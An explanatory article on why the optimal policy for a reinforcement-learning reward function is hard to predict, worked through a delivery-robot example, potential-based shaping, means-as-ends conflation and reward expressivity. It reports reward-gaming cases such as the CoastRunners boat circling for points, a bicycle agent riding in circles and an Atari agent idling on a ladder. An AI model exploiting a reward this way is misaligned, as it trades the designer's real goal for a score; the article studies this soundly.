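# Why the best policy for a reward function is hard to predict

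## What is a reward function, and what does an agent do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a method for training a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. Researchers have used it for games, robots and language models. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number for each thing the agent can do in each situation. A training algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns the largest total over a whole run. Because the designer sets the numbers for single steps, a person looking at them may well not see which behaviour earns the largest total. This also makes mistakes in the numbers hard to spot.

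Most designers still design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which designers propose a reward, train an agent on it, look at the agent's behaviour, and revise the reward. Language models now often propose and revise the rewards. The paper reports that the resulting agents can score well on benchmarks through unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

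### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a delivery robot begins each run at its charging dock. At each step there, it can stay and receive a reward of b, or it can set off down a corridor. The tenth move along the corridor delivers a parcel, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one run from start to finish. No other step gives a reward. The designer wants the parcel delivered, and she added b to keep the battery charged.

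*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) presents the standard model for problems of this kind, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state describes everything about the situation that the model includes, such as "at the dock" or "four moves down the corridor". The battery's charge is not part of the state, so staying gives the same reward b whether the battery is full or empty. An action is a choice available to the agent in a state. The agent can stay or roll at the dock, but it can only keep rolling in the corridor.

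The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. When the robot rolls from the fourth position, it reaches the fifth with probability 1. If the floor were wet and the wheels slipped one time in ten, it would reach the fifth position with probability 0.9 and stay in the fourth with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

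During training, a simulator usually supplies the dynamics. Chi and colleagues describe the ideal simulator as a program that takes any state and action and returns a next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. Real simulators only approximate this. For example, if the programmer left out the wet floor, the agent trains in a building where floors are always dry.

The reward function, r(s,a), gives the number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. For the robot, r(dock, stay) = b, r(last corridor position, roll) = 1, and every other reward is zero. In some papers, the reward also depends on the next state, or depends only on the current state, but these differences don't affect anything below.

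A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice can be random. For example, "always roll" and "stay for ever" are policies, and so is tossing a coin at the dock on every step to choose an action.

### Adding up over time

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward received now counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much, and two steps later 0.81 times as much. Dai (2022) gives two interpretations of discounting in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*. In the first, rewards are money, and later earnings are discounted for interest to give their present value. In the second, rewards keep their full size, but the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, after which there are no more rewards. With γ = 0.9, that chance is one in ten.

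The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. Suppose the robot stays for two steps and then leaves. It collects b, then γb, then nothing for nine moves, then the parcel's reward with eleven steps of delay, so its return is b + γb + γ¹¹.

Chance in the dynamics or in the policy can make the return differ from run to run. The usual score for a policy π is therefore its expected return, J(π), the average over all the runs it might produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that such a score ranks all policies, and that a different score will typically rank them differently, with different policies at the top. A designer who writes r is therefore ranking all possible behaviours,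 including those she has never thought of.

### From the reward to the action

An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate reward would ignore later rewards. An action's Q-value includes them. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Under "always roll", rolling at the dock has an immediate reward of 0 but a Q-value of γ⁹, because the parcel's reward arrives nine steps after the first move.

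Chi and colleagues note that at least one policy without any randomness is best from every state at once. Its Q-values, written Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q⋆(s′,a′)

The left side is the long-run value of taking action a in state s if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. On the right, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, the only term that the designer writes directly. The dynamics enter through P(s′|s,a), the probability that the action leads to the next state s′. The term max Q⋆(s′,a′) is the value of the best action a′ in s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ discounts it by one step.

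For the robot at the dock the equation comes down to two lines:

Q⋆(dock, stay) = b + γ · max{Q⋆(dock, stay), Q⋆(dock, roll)}

Q⋆(dock, roll) = 0 + γ · Q⋆(first corridor position, roll)

Q⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. A procedure called value iteration finds it. The procedure starts with any guess for all the Q-values, puts the guess into the right side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the robot's table starts at zero, the first pass fills in only the two rewards, b at the dock and 1 at the last corridor position. The value of the parcel then moves back one position per pass, discounted by another factor of γ each time, and reaches the dock on the tenth pass. By then the value of staying includes ten bonuses, each discounted by one more factor of γ than the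 one before.

*Error whitening* (2026) explains that an agent given the optimal values, Q⋆, decides optimally by being greedy, that is, by taking the action with the highest value in its present state. It doesn't need to look ahead because the values already account for future rewards. If two actions tie for the highest value, either is optimal, so, as Dai notes, the optimal policy need not be unique even though the optimal values are.

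The designer writes r, which, together with the dynamics and γ, determines Q⋆. The optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q⋆, but the designer usually doesn't see Q⋆. When a problem is too large for a complete table, the algorithm has to approximate, and the policy that training produces, called the learned policy, may fall short of the optimal one.

### Where a policy spends its time

There is a second way to write J, and it makes the designer's position plainer. Instead of adding up rewards step by step along a run, count how often the policy takes each action in each state, and multiply by what that action pays there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the count as

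d(s,a) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. These are the policy's discounted visits, and the literature calls them its occupancy measure. A visit on the first step counts 1, a visit on the next step γ, and so on down. (Some authors, Chi and colleagues among them, also multiply by 1 − γ so that all the visits add up to 1.) Since r(s,a) is the same number whenever the visit happens, one can take it outside the sum over time, and the expected return becomes

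J(π) = Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a)

with the sum now over all pairs of state and action. For the robot, all but two terms vanish:

J(π) = d(dock, stay) · b + d(last corridor position, roll) · 1

"Stay for ever" keeps adding visits to the first term and adds none to the second. "Always roll" never stays, and it makes the delivering move only once, late. Every other policy falls between these two.

The visits describe the behaviour completely, or nearly so. According to *AutoQD* (2025), policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one under standard assumptions, and Karwowski and colleagues show how to recover the policy from its visits in every state that it reaches. The identity therefore splits the expected return into the rewards, r, and the visits, d. The designer chooses only r, while d depends on the policy, the dynamics and γ. The dynamics also limit which values of d are possible. For example,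 the robot must make nine unrewarded moves before it can deliver a parcel. Optimisation searches the possible values of d for the one that gives the highest expected return under r. Designers tend to look at r alone, and Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that even experts typically interpret a reward as a judgement of how good a single state and action is.

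### The reward and the task

Nothing so far determines what r should be. The delivery robot's designer would judge a finished robot by whether the parcel arrives. This kind of measure is the task metric, which Booth and colleagues define as a function from a whole run to a number, separate from the reward the agent trains on. They also quote the field's standard textbook, in which Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. The bonus b goes against this advice. It isn't part of the task metric, and the designer added it to the reward because she believed a charged battery would help.

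A reward function that differs from the task metric is not necessarily a mistake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an optimal reward function for a particular learning agent, a range of environments and a set of candidate reward functions. The agent learns from each candidate, and a fitness function, which serves as the task metric, scores the agent's entire history. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

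In Singh and colleagues' main illustration, the best reward function differs from the fitness function. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness increases by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The most direct translation of the fitness function, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best reward function gave the hungry agent −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had some such penalty for thirst.

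That partly supports the robot designer's choice. Adding a reward for something that only serves the task can help an agent that has to learn within a limited lifetime. But the size of the addition mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value did well. Other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored worse, because they made that state so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough. A robot that sat on its dock with a full battery would fail in the same way.

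In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call the designer's task the reward design problem and credit the idea to Singh and his co-authors. In their version, the designer has a true reward function in mind, a model of the world without rewards, a set of proxy rewards she could write down, and a model of how the agent will respond to each. She has to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores highest by the true reward. Singh and colleagues let the reward depart from the fitness function on purpose, to make up for the agent's limits, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are concerned with departures caused by designers' mistakes. To solve either version, the designer has to predict the behaviour a reward function will produce.

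Turner's 2019 post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* describes this difficulty for rewards that depend on what the agent observes, such as a camera image, rather than on the full state of the world. Many states can produce the same image, so even an ideal judge could not say how good an image is. If the reward is the number of blue pixels, an agent that can show itself a solid blue picture would get more reward by staring at it forever, even though the reward sounds like one for looking at blue objects. The environment's dynamics determine whether the agent can do this. Turner concludes that a reward function can be aligned only in a particular environment, never by itself.

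The post makes an exception for the case where the agent sees the full state. In that case, at least in deterministic environments with finitely many states, there is always a reward function whose only optimal policy is the desired one. One such function gives the agent a reward of −1 for every departure from the desired policy and 0 otherwise. But a designer who can write that function already knows what the agent should do in every state.

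## Why can the best policy not be read off the rewards one by one?

Give the delivery robot a bonus of b = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The delivery now pays a hundred times as much as one step of charging, and a designer comparing the two numbers would expect the robot to deliver. The optimal policy is to stay at the dock for ever. A robot that stays collects 0.01 on every step, so its return is

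0.01 + 0.01·0.99 + 0.01·0.99² + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.00

A robot that leaves at once receives the parcel's reward after nine steps of delay, which gives a return of 0.99⁹ = 0.914.

"Stay for ever" has a higher return than "Always roll" because it makes many more discounted visits to its reward. It makes 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 discounted visits to the dock's bonus, while "Always roll" makes only 0.914 of a discounted visit to the delivering move. The delivery's reward is 100 times as large as the bonus, but the bonus gets about 109 times as many discounted visits.

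If the robot charges for k steps and then delivers, its return is (1 − 0.99ᵏ)·1.00 + 0.99ᵏ·0.914, a weighted average of the two returns above that rises with k. Delaying delivery by one more step therefore always increases the return, so the best policy is never to deliver. The discounted bonuses only overtake 0.914 on the 244th step, so someone who kept a running total for the first two hundred steps would still think that staying was the worse choice.

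The best policy depends on how the reward for one delivery compares with the reward for an endless series of charging steps. The designer compared the delivery with only one such step. In that comparison, delivering a parcel is far better, so a ratio of 100 to 1 seems generous and neither number looks wrong.

### Loops

The dock is the simplest case of a loop, a series of steps that returns the agent to its starting point. Suppose one lap takes k steps and yields a discounted total reward of c. Endless laps then yield c/(1 − γᵏ), while a goal that gives reward R once, after n steps, yields γⁿR. For any positive c, the loop yields more if γ is close enough to 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the loop's total grows without bound and eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. In that case, a penalty on the loop helps only if it is large enough to cancel the reward from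 the rest of the lap.

Designers often create loops while trying to help the agent learn. A reward for success alone can be hard to learn from, as Booth and colleagues note, so designers often replace it with rewards that arrive along the way. Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning rather than to state the task.

In an early case of shaping gone wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting more reward on every lap.

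Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If a bonus of 3 is added for each step toward the goal, an ordinary step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions for long enough will therefore collect more reward than it could get by reaching the goal.

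The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players get points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

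The boat's policy was learned, and nobody computed the optimal one. But according to OpenAI, the circling boat scored more than a boat can score by completing the course normally, so a normal race can't be optimal for that score. More training would not have turned the agent back towards the finish line. DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of shaping that changed the optimal policy. This is slightly inaccurate, since the points were the game's own score and not guidance added by OpenAI, but the loop works the same way in both cases.

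### Adding the same number to every reward

Because rewards accumulate, a designer can also change the optimal policy without changing how any two rewards compare. Suppose she adds a constant c to every reward, which leaves the difference between any two rewards the same. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy collects c on every step and every return rises by c/(1 − γ).

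When episodes can end, some policies collect c for more steps than others, and a run of N steps gains c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). If we subtract 0.01 from every reward for the robot with b = 0.01, staying earns nothing. A delivery takes ten moves, whose penalties add up to 0.096 after discounting, so its return falls from 0.914 to 0.818. This is still more than zero, so the optimal policy switches from staying to delivering.

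The optimal policy can also switch from delivering to staying. Without the charging bonus, delivering is optimal. If we then add 0.02 to every reward, staying earns 2.00 and delivering earns 0.914 + 0.191 = 1.105, so it is again optimal for the robot to stay on its dock forever.

A positive constant favours surviving, and a negative one favours finishing. Finishing need not mean finishing the task, though. Imagine an open stairwell beside the dock, where a fall ends the episode in one step and has no reward of its own. With no charging bonus and a penalty of 0.2 on every step, delivering has a return of about −1.00 and staying has a return of −20. Falling down the stairs costs 0.2, so it is the optimal policy. (If the agent went on paying the penalty for ever after the end of the episode, the constant would be harmless again. In practice the rewards stop.)

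Designers still have a good reason to use negative constants, which can speed up learning. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared two reward functions on a chain of 60 states with a goal at one end. One gave +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave −1 for every step until the goal. Walking straight to the goal is optimal under both, but the agent learned faster from the penalties. An agent that starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives only zeros has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by accident. With penalties, it moves away from actions it has already tried.

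Sowerby and colleagues then let an algorithm choose a separate reward for every state of the chain. All the intermediate rewards came out negative, which they say was needed to keep the agent from preferring those rewards to the goal. In another test, they drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, with each state's reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05 percent, made the intended policy optimal. This suggests that even in a small world, only a tiny fraction of reward functions may make a particular policy optimal in every state. It doesn't estimate how often designers fail, because designers don't pick rewards at random.

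### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Rewards added to guide an agent can create a loop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early users of shaping had noticed that if an agent was rewarded for entering some area and not penalized for leaving it, the agent could gain more reward by going back repeatedly. The natural remedy is to penalize leaving.

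Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising she thinks the state is. For each move from s to a next state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

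In Klassen's row of four positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus.

To see why this works in general, follow a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

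The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, in the first bracket, and once with a minus sign, when γ multiplies the second bracket. The two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential, in what mathematicians call a telescoping sum. After N steps only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of its final state to zero. In both cases the agent's total changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies is unchanged. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

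The slides prove the theorem differently, using the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q⋆(s,a) and regrouping the terms gives the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards, whose solution is Q⋆(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

The designer could apply this to the delivery robot, keeping the original bonus of 0.01 and setting the potential to 0.5 at the dock and 0 at the end of the episode. Each step of staying then brings an extra 0.99·0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, which adds up to −0.5 over an endless stay. A delivery also loses 0.5 in total, whatever the potentials in the corridor. If they are all zero, the robot loses the whole 0.5 on its first move. If they rise towards the far end, it can earn small bonuses on the way and lose them again when it delivers.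 Staying is now worth 0.50 and delivering 0.414, so the gap is still 0.086 and the robot still stays.

The formula also shows what was wrong with the charging bonus. For 0.01 per step of staying to be a potential-based reward, γΦ(dock) − Φ(dock) would have to equal 0.01, which requires a potential of −1 at the dock. With a potential of zero everywhere else, the formula also gives the robot a reward of 1 for leaving the dock, which the designer left out. When that reward is added to the original ones, staying is worth 1.00 and delivering is worth 1.914, so the robot delivers its parcel.

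When researchers train a robot to track a target, such as a desired speed, they can reward either its current tracking score at each step or the improvement in that score since the previous step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these two methods on a locomotion task and identifies rewarding improvement as the potential-based form.

### What the theorem does not cover

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward function, so it cannot correct a bad policy caused by a mistake in that function. The robot with b = 0.01 stays on its dock under every choice of potentials, provided they are zero where the episode ends.

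The theorem also has a converse. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adding any other kind of reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Such a bonus will do this in some environments, but not necessarily in the one at hand. For example, a charging bonus of 0.005 makes staying worth only 0.50, so the robot still delivers as intended. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A designer has to know the task's dynamics to use an arbitrary bonus safely, whereas potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

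Grześ shows why the requirement about final states matters with an example that has two possible endings. Ending g₁ has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and ending g₂ has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent choosing between them from a state with potential 0 should prefer g₂. But with shaping it receives 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so g₁ gives the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.1. This happens because the telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the final state the agent reaches.

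Something similar happens when a simulator cuts every run off after a fixed number of steps, which is common in training. The state the agent is in at the cutoff becomes a final state, and Grześ shows that its potential must count as zero there, even if it is nonzero in the middle of a run. For the delivery robot, a potential of 0.2 at the end of a delivery would add 0.181 to the return of "always roll" and make it the optimal policy. The designer wanted that policy, but it would be optimal only because of a bug.

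The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster, or that it will learn the optimal policy at all. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, V⋆(s), meaning the highest Q⋆ available there. With that choice, every optimal value in the shaped problem is zero, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. But a designer who knew V⋆ would have little left to learn from training, so in practice designers use a guess at V⋆. For a grid in which moves succeed 80 percent of the time, one guess in the slides is the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and his co-authors report that potentials built from distances and subgoals can cut learning time substantially.

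Dai found that shaping can change one measure of a problem's difficulty by at most a factor of two. The measure is the expected reward an agent gives up in getting from one state to another, for the pair of states where this is highest. Learning time in a particular experiment could still change by more.

### When a means becomes an end

The charging bonus rewards charging, which is only a means to the delivery. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how much harm comes from adding a small reward for a means to an otherwise correct reward function.

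The model has three states. In the common state the agent receives 0, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to the instrumental goal, where it receives −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then sends it back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting.

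With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Now suppose somebody sets the reward at the instrumental goal to M/20 = 5 instead of −1, to encourage the agent to get there. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. Staying there is now the best policy under the mistaken rewards, though it is the worst under the true ones, even though the reward at the terminal goal is still twenty times as large.

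Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, the mistaken reward function is

(1 − β)·r + β·V⋆

where r is the true reward and V⋆(s) is now the relative value of a state, meaning how much more than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect to collect from there. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 0 the rewards are correct, and at β = 1 the agent receives the value of each state as if it were a reward.

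The paper's main theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is optimal for the mixed rewards has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so a β of 0.1 requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the paper's exact condition already holds once β exceeds roughly 0.02.

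The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however small, the problem occurs in some sufficiently extreme environment, not in every environment. In the example above, a β of 0.01 would not change the optimal policy. The theorem also covers only this three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit while some valuable but poorly rewarded state is easy to revisit, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also concede that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their exact formula.

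A designer can write such a mixture by hand, as in shaping, but the paper focuses more on reward functions that an algorithm learns from human choices. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and prefer the step that leads somewhere more promising. A common learning method treats these choices as comparisons of immediate reward only. With unlimited data, it recovers V⋆ plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state model, this produces the worst policy for any M slightly above 1, provided ε is small. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method instead learns some mixture of reward and value.

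The paper's evidence from outside the model is a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This is one game, and nobody measured β in it, but it has both features that matter in the model: the agent could reach the top rung any number of times, and it could complete the level only once.

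Potential-based shaping with Φ = V⋆ also uses the value of a state, but it does no harm because it rewards changes in value. An agent that stays in a valuable state receives nothing for the value it already has, and one that leaves is penalized for the value it loses. In a discounted task, this shaping turns the expected reward for each action into its advantage, Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study of learned rewards by Knox and co-authors, in which the exact advantage preserved the optimal policies. When the learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents trained on it did poorly in a set of tasks with episodes that end. A small error that gives some loop a positive total reward is enough to bring back the robot's problem at the dock.

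## How does the environment decide which policy is best?

Suppose the delivery robot's designer lowers the charging bonus slightly, to b = 0.009, and keeps γ at 0.99. Staying at the dock forever is now worth 0.009/(1 − 0.99) = 0.900. Delivering in ten moves is still worth 0.914, so the optimal policy is to deliver, as she intended. A customer then puts the robot, with the same rewards, in a building where the corridor takes twelve moves. The parcel's reward now arrives two steps later and is worth 0.99¹¹ = 0.895, so the optimal policy is to stay at the dock.

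A slippery floor has the same effect as a longer corridor. Suppose the robot again needs ten successful moves, but each attempt fails with probability 0.2 and leaves it where it is. Let V(k) be the expected return of a robot that keeps rolling and still needs k successful moves. With one move to go, it either succeeds and receives 1, or fails and faces the same problem one step later:

V(1) = 0.8·1 + 0.2·0.99·V(1)

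This gives V(1) = 0.8/0.802 = 0.9975. With more moves to go, a success brings no reward yet and leaves k − 1 moves:

V(k) = 0.8·0.99·V(k − 1) + 0.2·0.99·V(k)

This gives V(k) = (0.792/0.802)·V(k − 1), or about 0.9875·V(k − 1). Each extra move reduces the robot's return by about 1.25 percent, compared with 1 percent on a dry floor. Multiplying 0.9975 by 0.9875 nine times gives V(10) = 0.891, which is less than 0.900, so the robot stays.

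If attempts failed with a probability of only 0.1, delivering would be worth 0.903 and the robot would still set off. The optimal policy changes when the failure probability reaches about 0.13. A designer who hasn't measured how often the wheels slip can't tell from the rewards alone which policy is optimal.

The split between rewards and discounted visits explains why. In every one of these buildings, a robot that stays makes 100 discounted visits to the charging bonus. A robot can make at most 0.914 discounted visits to the delivering move in the first building, 0.895 in the longer one and 0.891 on the slippery floor. The dynamics set these limits, so how small b must be depends on the building. In a corridor of n moves that always succeed, the robot delivers only if b is below 0.01·0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.0091 for ten moves and 0.0037 for a hundred. Reward functions for a small grid world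 have likewise failed when researchers moved the food and the water farther apart.

### One penalty for every bad state

The robot's designer can make delivery optimal in every building by setting the bonus to zero. For some instructions, no setting works in every environment. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. Ideally, the same reward function would work in every environment, but the paper gives a small example in which a natural one for "reach the goal and avoid bad states" does not.

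The agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 takes it through a bad state, such as a collision with a wall, for one step and then to the goal. Action 2 takes it through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it enters a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. That probability is zero for action 1 and 1 − p for action 2, so action 2 is the better choice whenever p is below 1.

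The agent now receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −r in every bad state, with γ = 0.8. Counting from the step after the choice, the agent visits a bad state exactly once if it takes action 1. With action 2, it makes 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 discounted visits if it slips and none otherwise, so the expected number of discounted visits is 5p.

With p = 0.1, action 2 makes half a bad visit on average, which reduces the expected penalty by 0.5r compared with action 1. It also misses the goal one time in ten, which lowers the expected reward by 0.1·0.8 = 0.08. Action 2 is therefore optimal if r is above 0.16. With p = 0.3, action 2 makes 1.5 bad visits on average and reaches the goal less often than action 1, so it is worse for every penalty, and a larger penalty widens the gap. At p = 0.2, both actions make one bad visit on average, so no penalty makes action 2 optimal. Just below p = 0.2, action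 2 is optimal only if the penalty is very large, above about 3.04 at p = 0.19.

At p = 0.3, r works only if it is below −0.48. Littman and colleagues point out that making r negative amounts to rewarding the agent for bumping into things. Returns depend on the expected number of visits to bad states, but the designer cares only whether that number is zero.

The example assumes one penalty for all bad states. A designer could instead set a penalty of 1 for the bad state on action 1's path and none for the trap, which would make action 2 optimal for every p below 1. But she would have to know which bad state was which, and she could not reuse the rule elsewhere. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, but say they have observed the same thing in large and natural state spaces.

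To fix this, Littman and colleagues add memory to the state. If the state records whether the agent has already entered a bad state, the designer can reward reaching the goal only when the agent has not. Action 1 then gets no reward, and action 2 is optimal for every p below 1. They propose a language of logical formulas that a program can translate into this kind of memory. The delivery robot's state similarly leaves out something it needs, the battery's charge.

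### Tasks that no reward function expresses

For some tasks, no Markov reward function (one whose rewards don't depend on the agent's history) works, even in a single, fully known environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for tasks described as sets of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and no other policy is.

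Abel and colleagues' simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, left and right. Suppose the agent visits both states, and the designer accepts only the two policies that use each action in exactly one state, left-right and right-left. If both policies are optimal, then left and right must both be best actions in each state. Left-left and right-right are therefore optimal too, although the designer rejects them. Abel and colleagues show that "always move in the same direction" on a grid is also inexpressible.

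A weaker requirement is that each acceptable policy have a higher return than each unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. If the designer rejects only right-right, a higher reward for left in both states gives that policy the lowest return. But it doesn't always help with the original task. Suppose the actions don't affect which state comes next, so all four policies visit each state equally often. The returns of left-right and right-left then add up to the same total as those of left-left and right-right, because each pair uses every action once in every state. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

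The designer usually needs only one good policy, and Turner's penalty of −1 for every departure from a policy makes that policy optimal, whichever one she chooses. But she can't always find a reward function that leaves the choice among several policies to the agent. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so these shares don't measure how often designers run into the problem.

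Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that is suitable in all of them. They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in.

If she does know it, a computer can do the design work. Their algorithm calculates the discounted visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and the others lower ones. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently, and the algorithm also detects when no solution exists. (If the rewards must come from a short list of permitted values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that there is probably no efficient method for every case.)

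Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a textbook grid with a flag, a fire and a floor where moves slip sideways 35 percent of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, they chose moves that could not end in it and relied on slips to make progress. Even in this small world, the usual rewards of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire led the agent to a slightly different policy.

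### Is there a shortcut to the best policy?

Abel and colleagues' algorithm starts from the acceptable policies and finds rewards. A designer who already has rewards would like to compute the best policy from them without training an agent. The difficulty of doing this depends on how the environment's dynamics are represented.

Computing the best policy is manageable given a complete table of the environment's transition probabilities, with one for every state, action and next state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that known methods take polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. They prove that the problem is also P-complete, or as hard as any problem that can be solved in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel is very unlikely to make solving it dramatically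 faster. Parallel processors can provide that speedup when the outcome of every action is certain.

Designers of realistic agents rarely have such a table. They have a simulator instead, and a short program can describe an enormous number of states. Thirty doors that can each be open or shut have 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, but a program needs only a few lines per door to describe them. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997) point out in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of such a description. A method that is fast relative to the size of the table can therefore be extremely slow relative to the length of the program.

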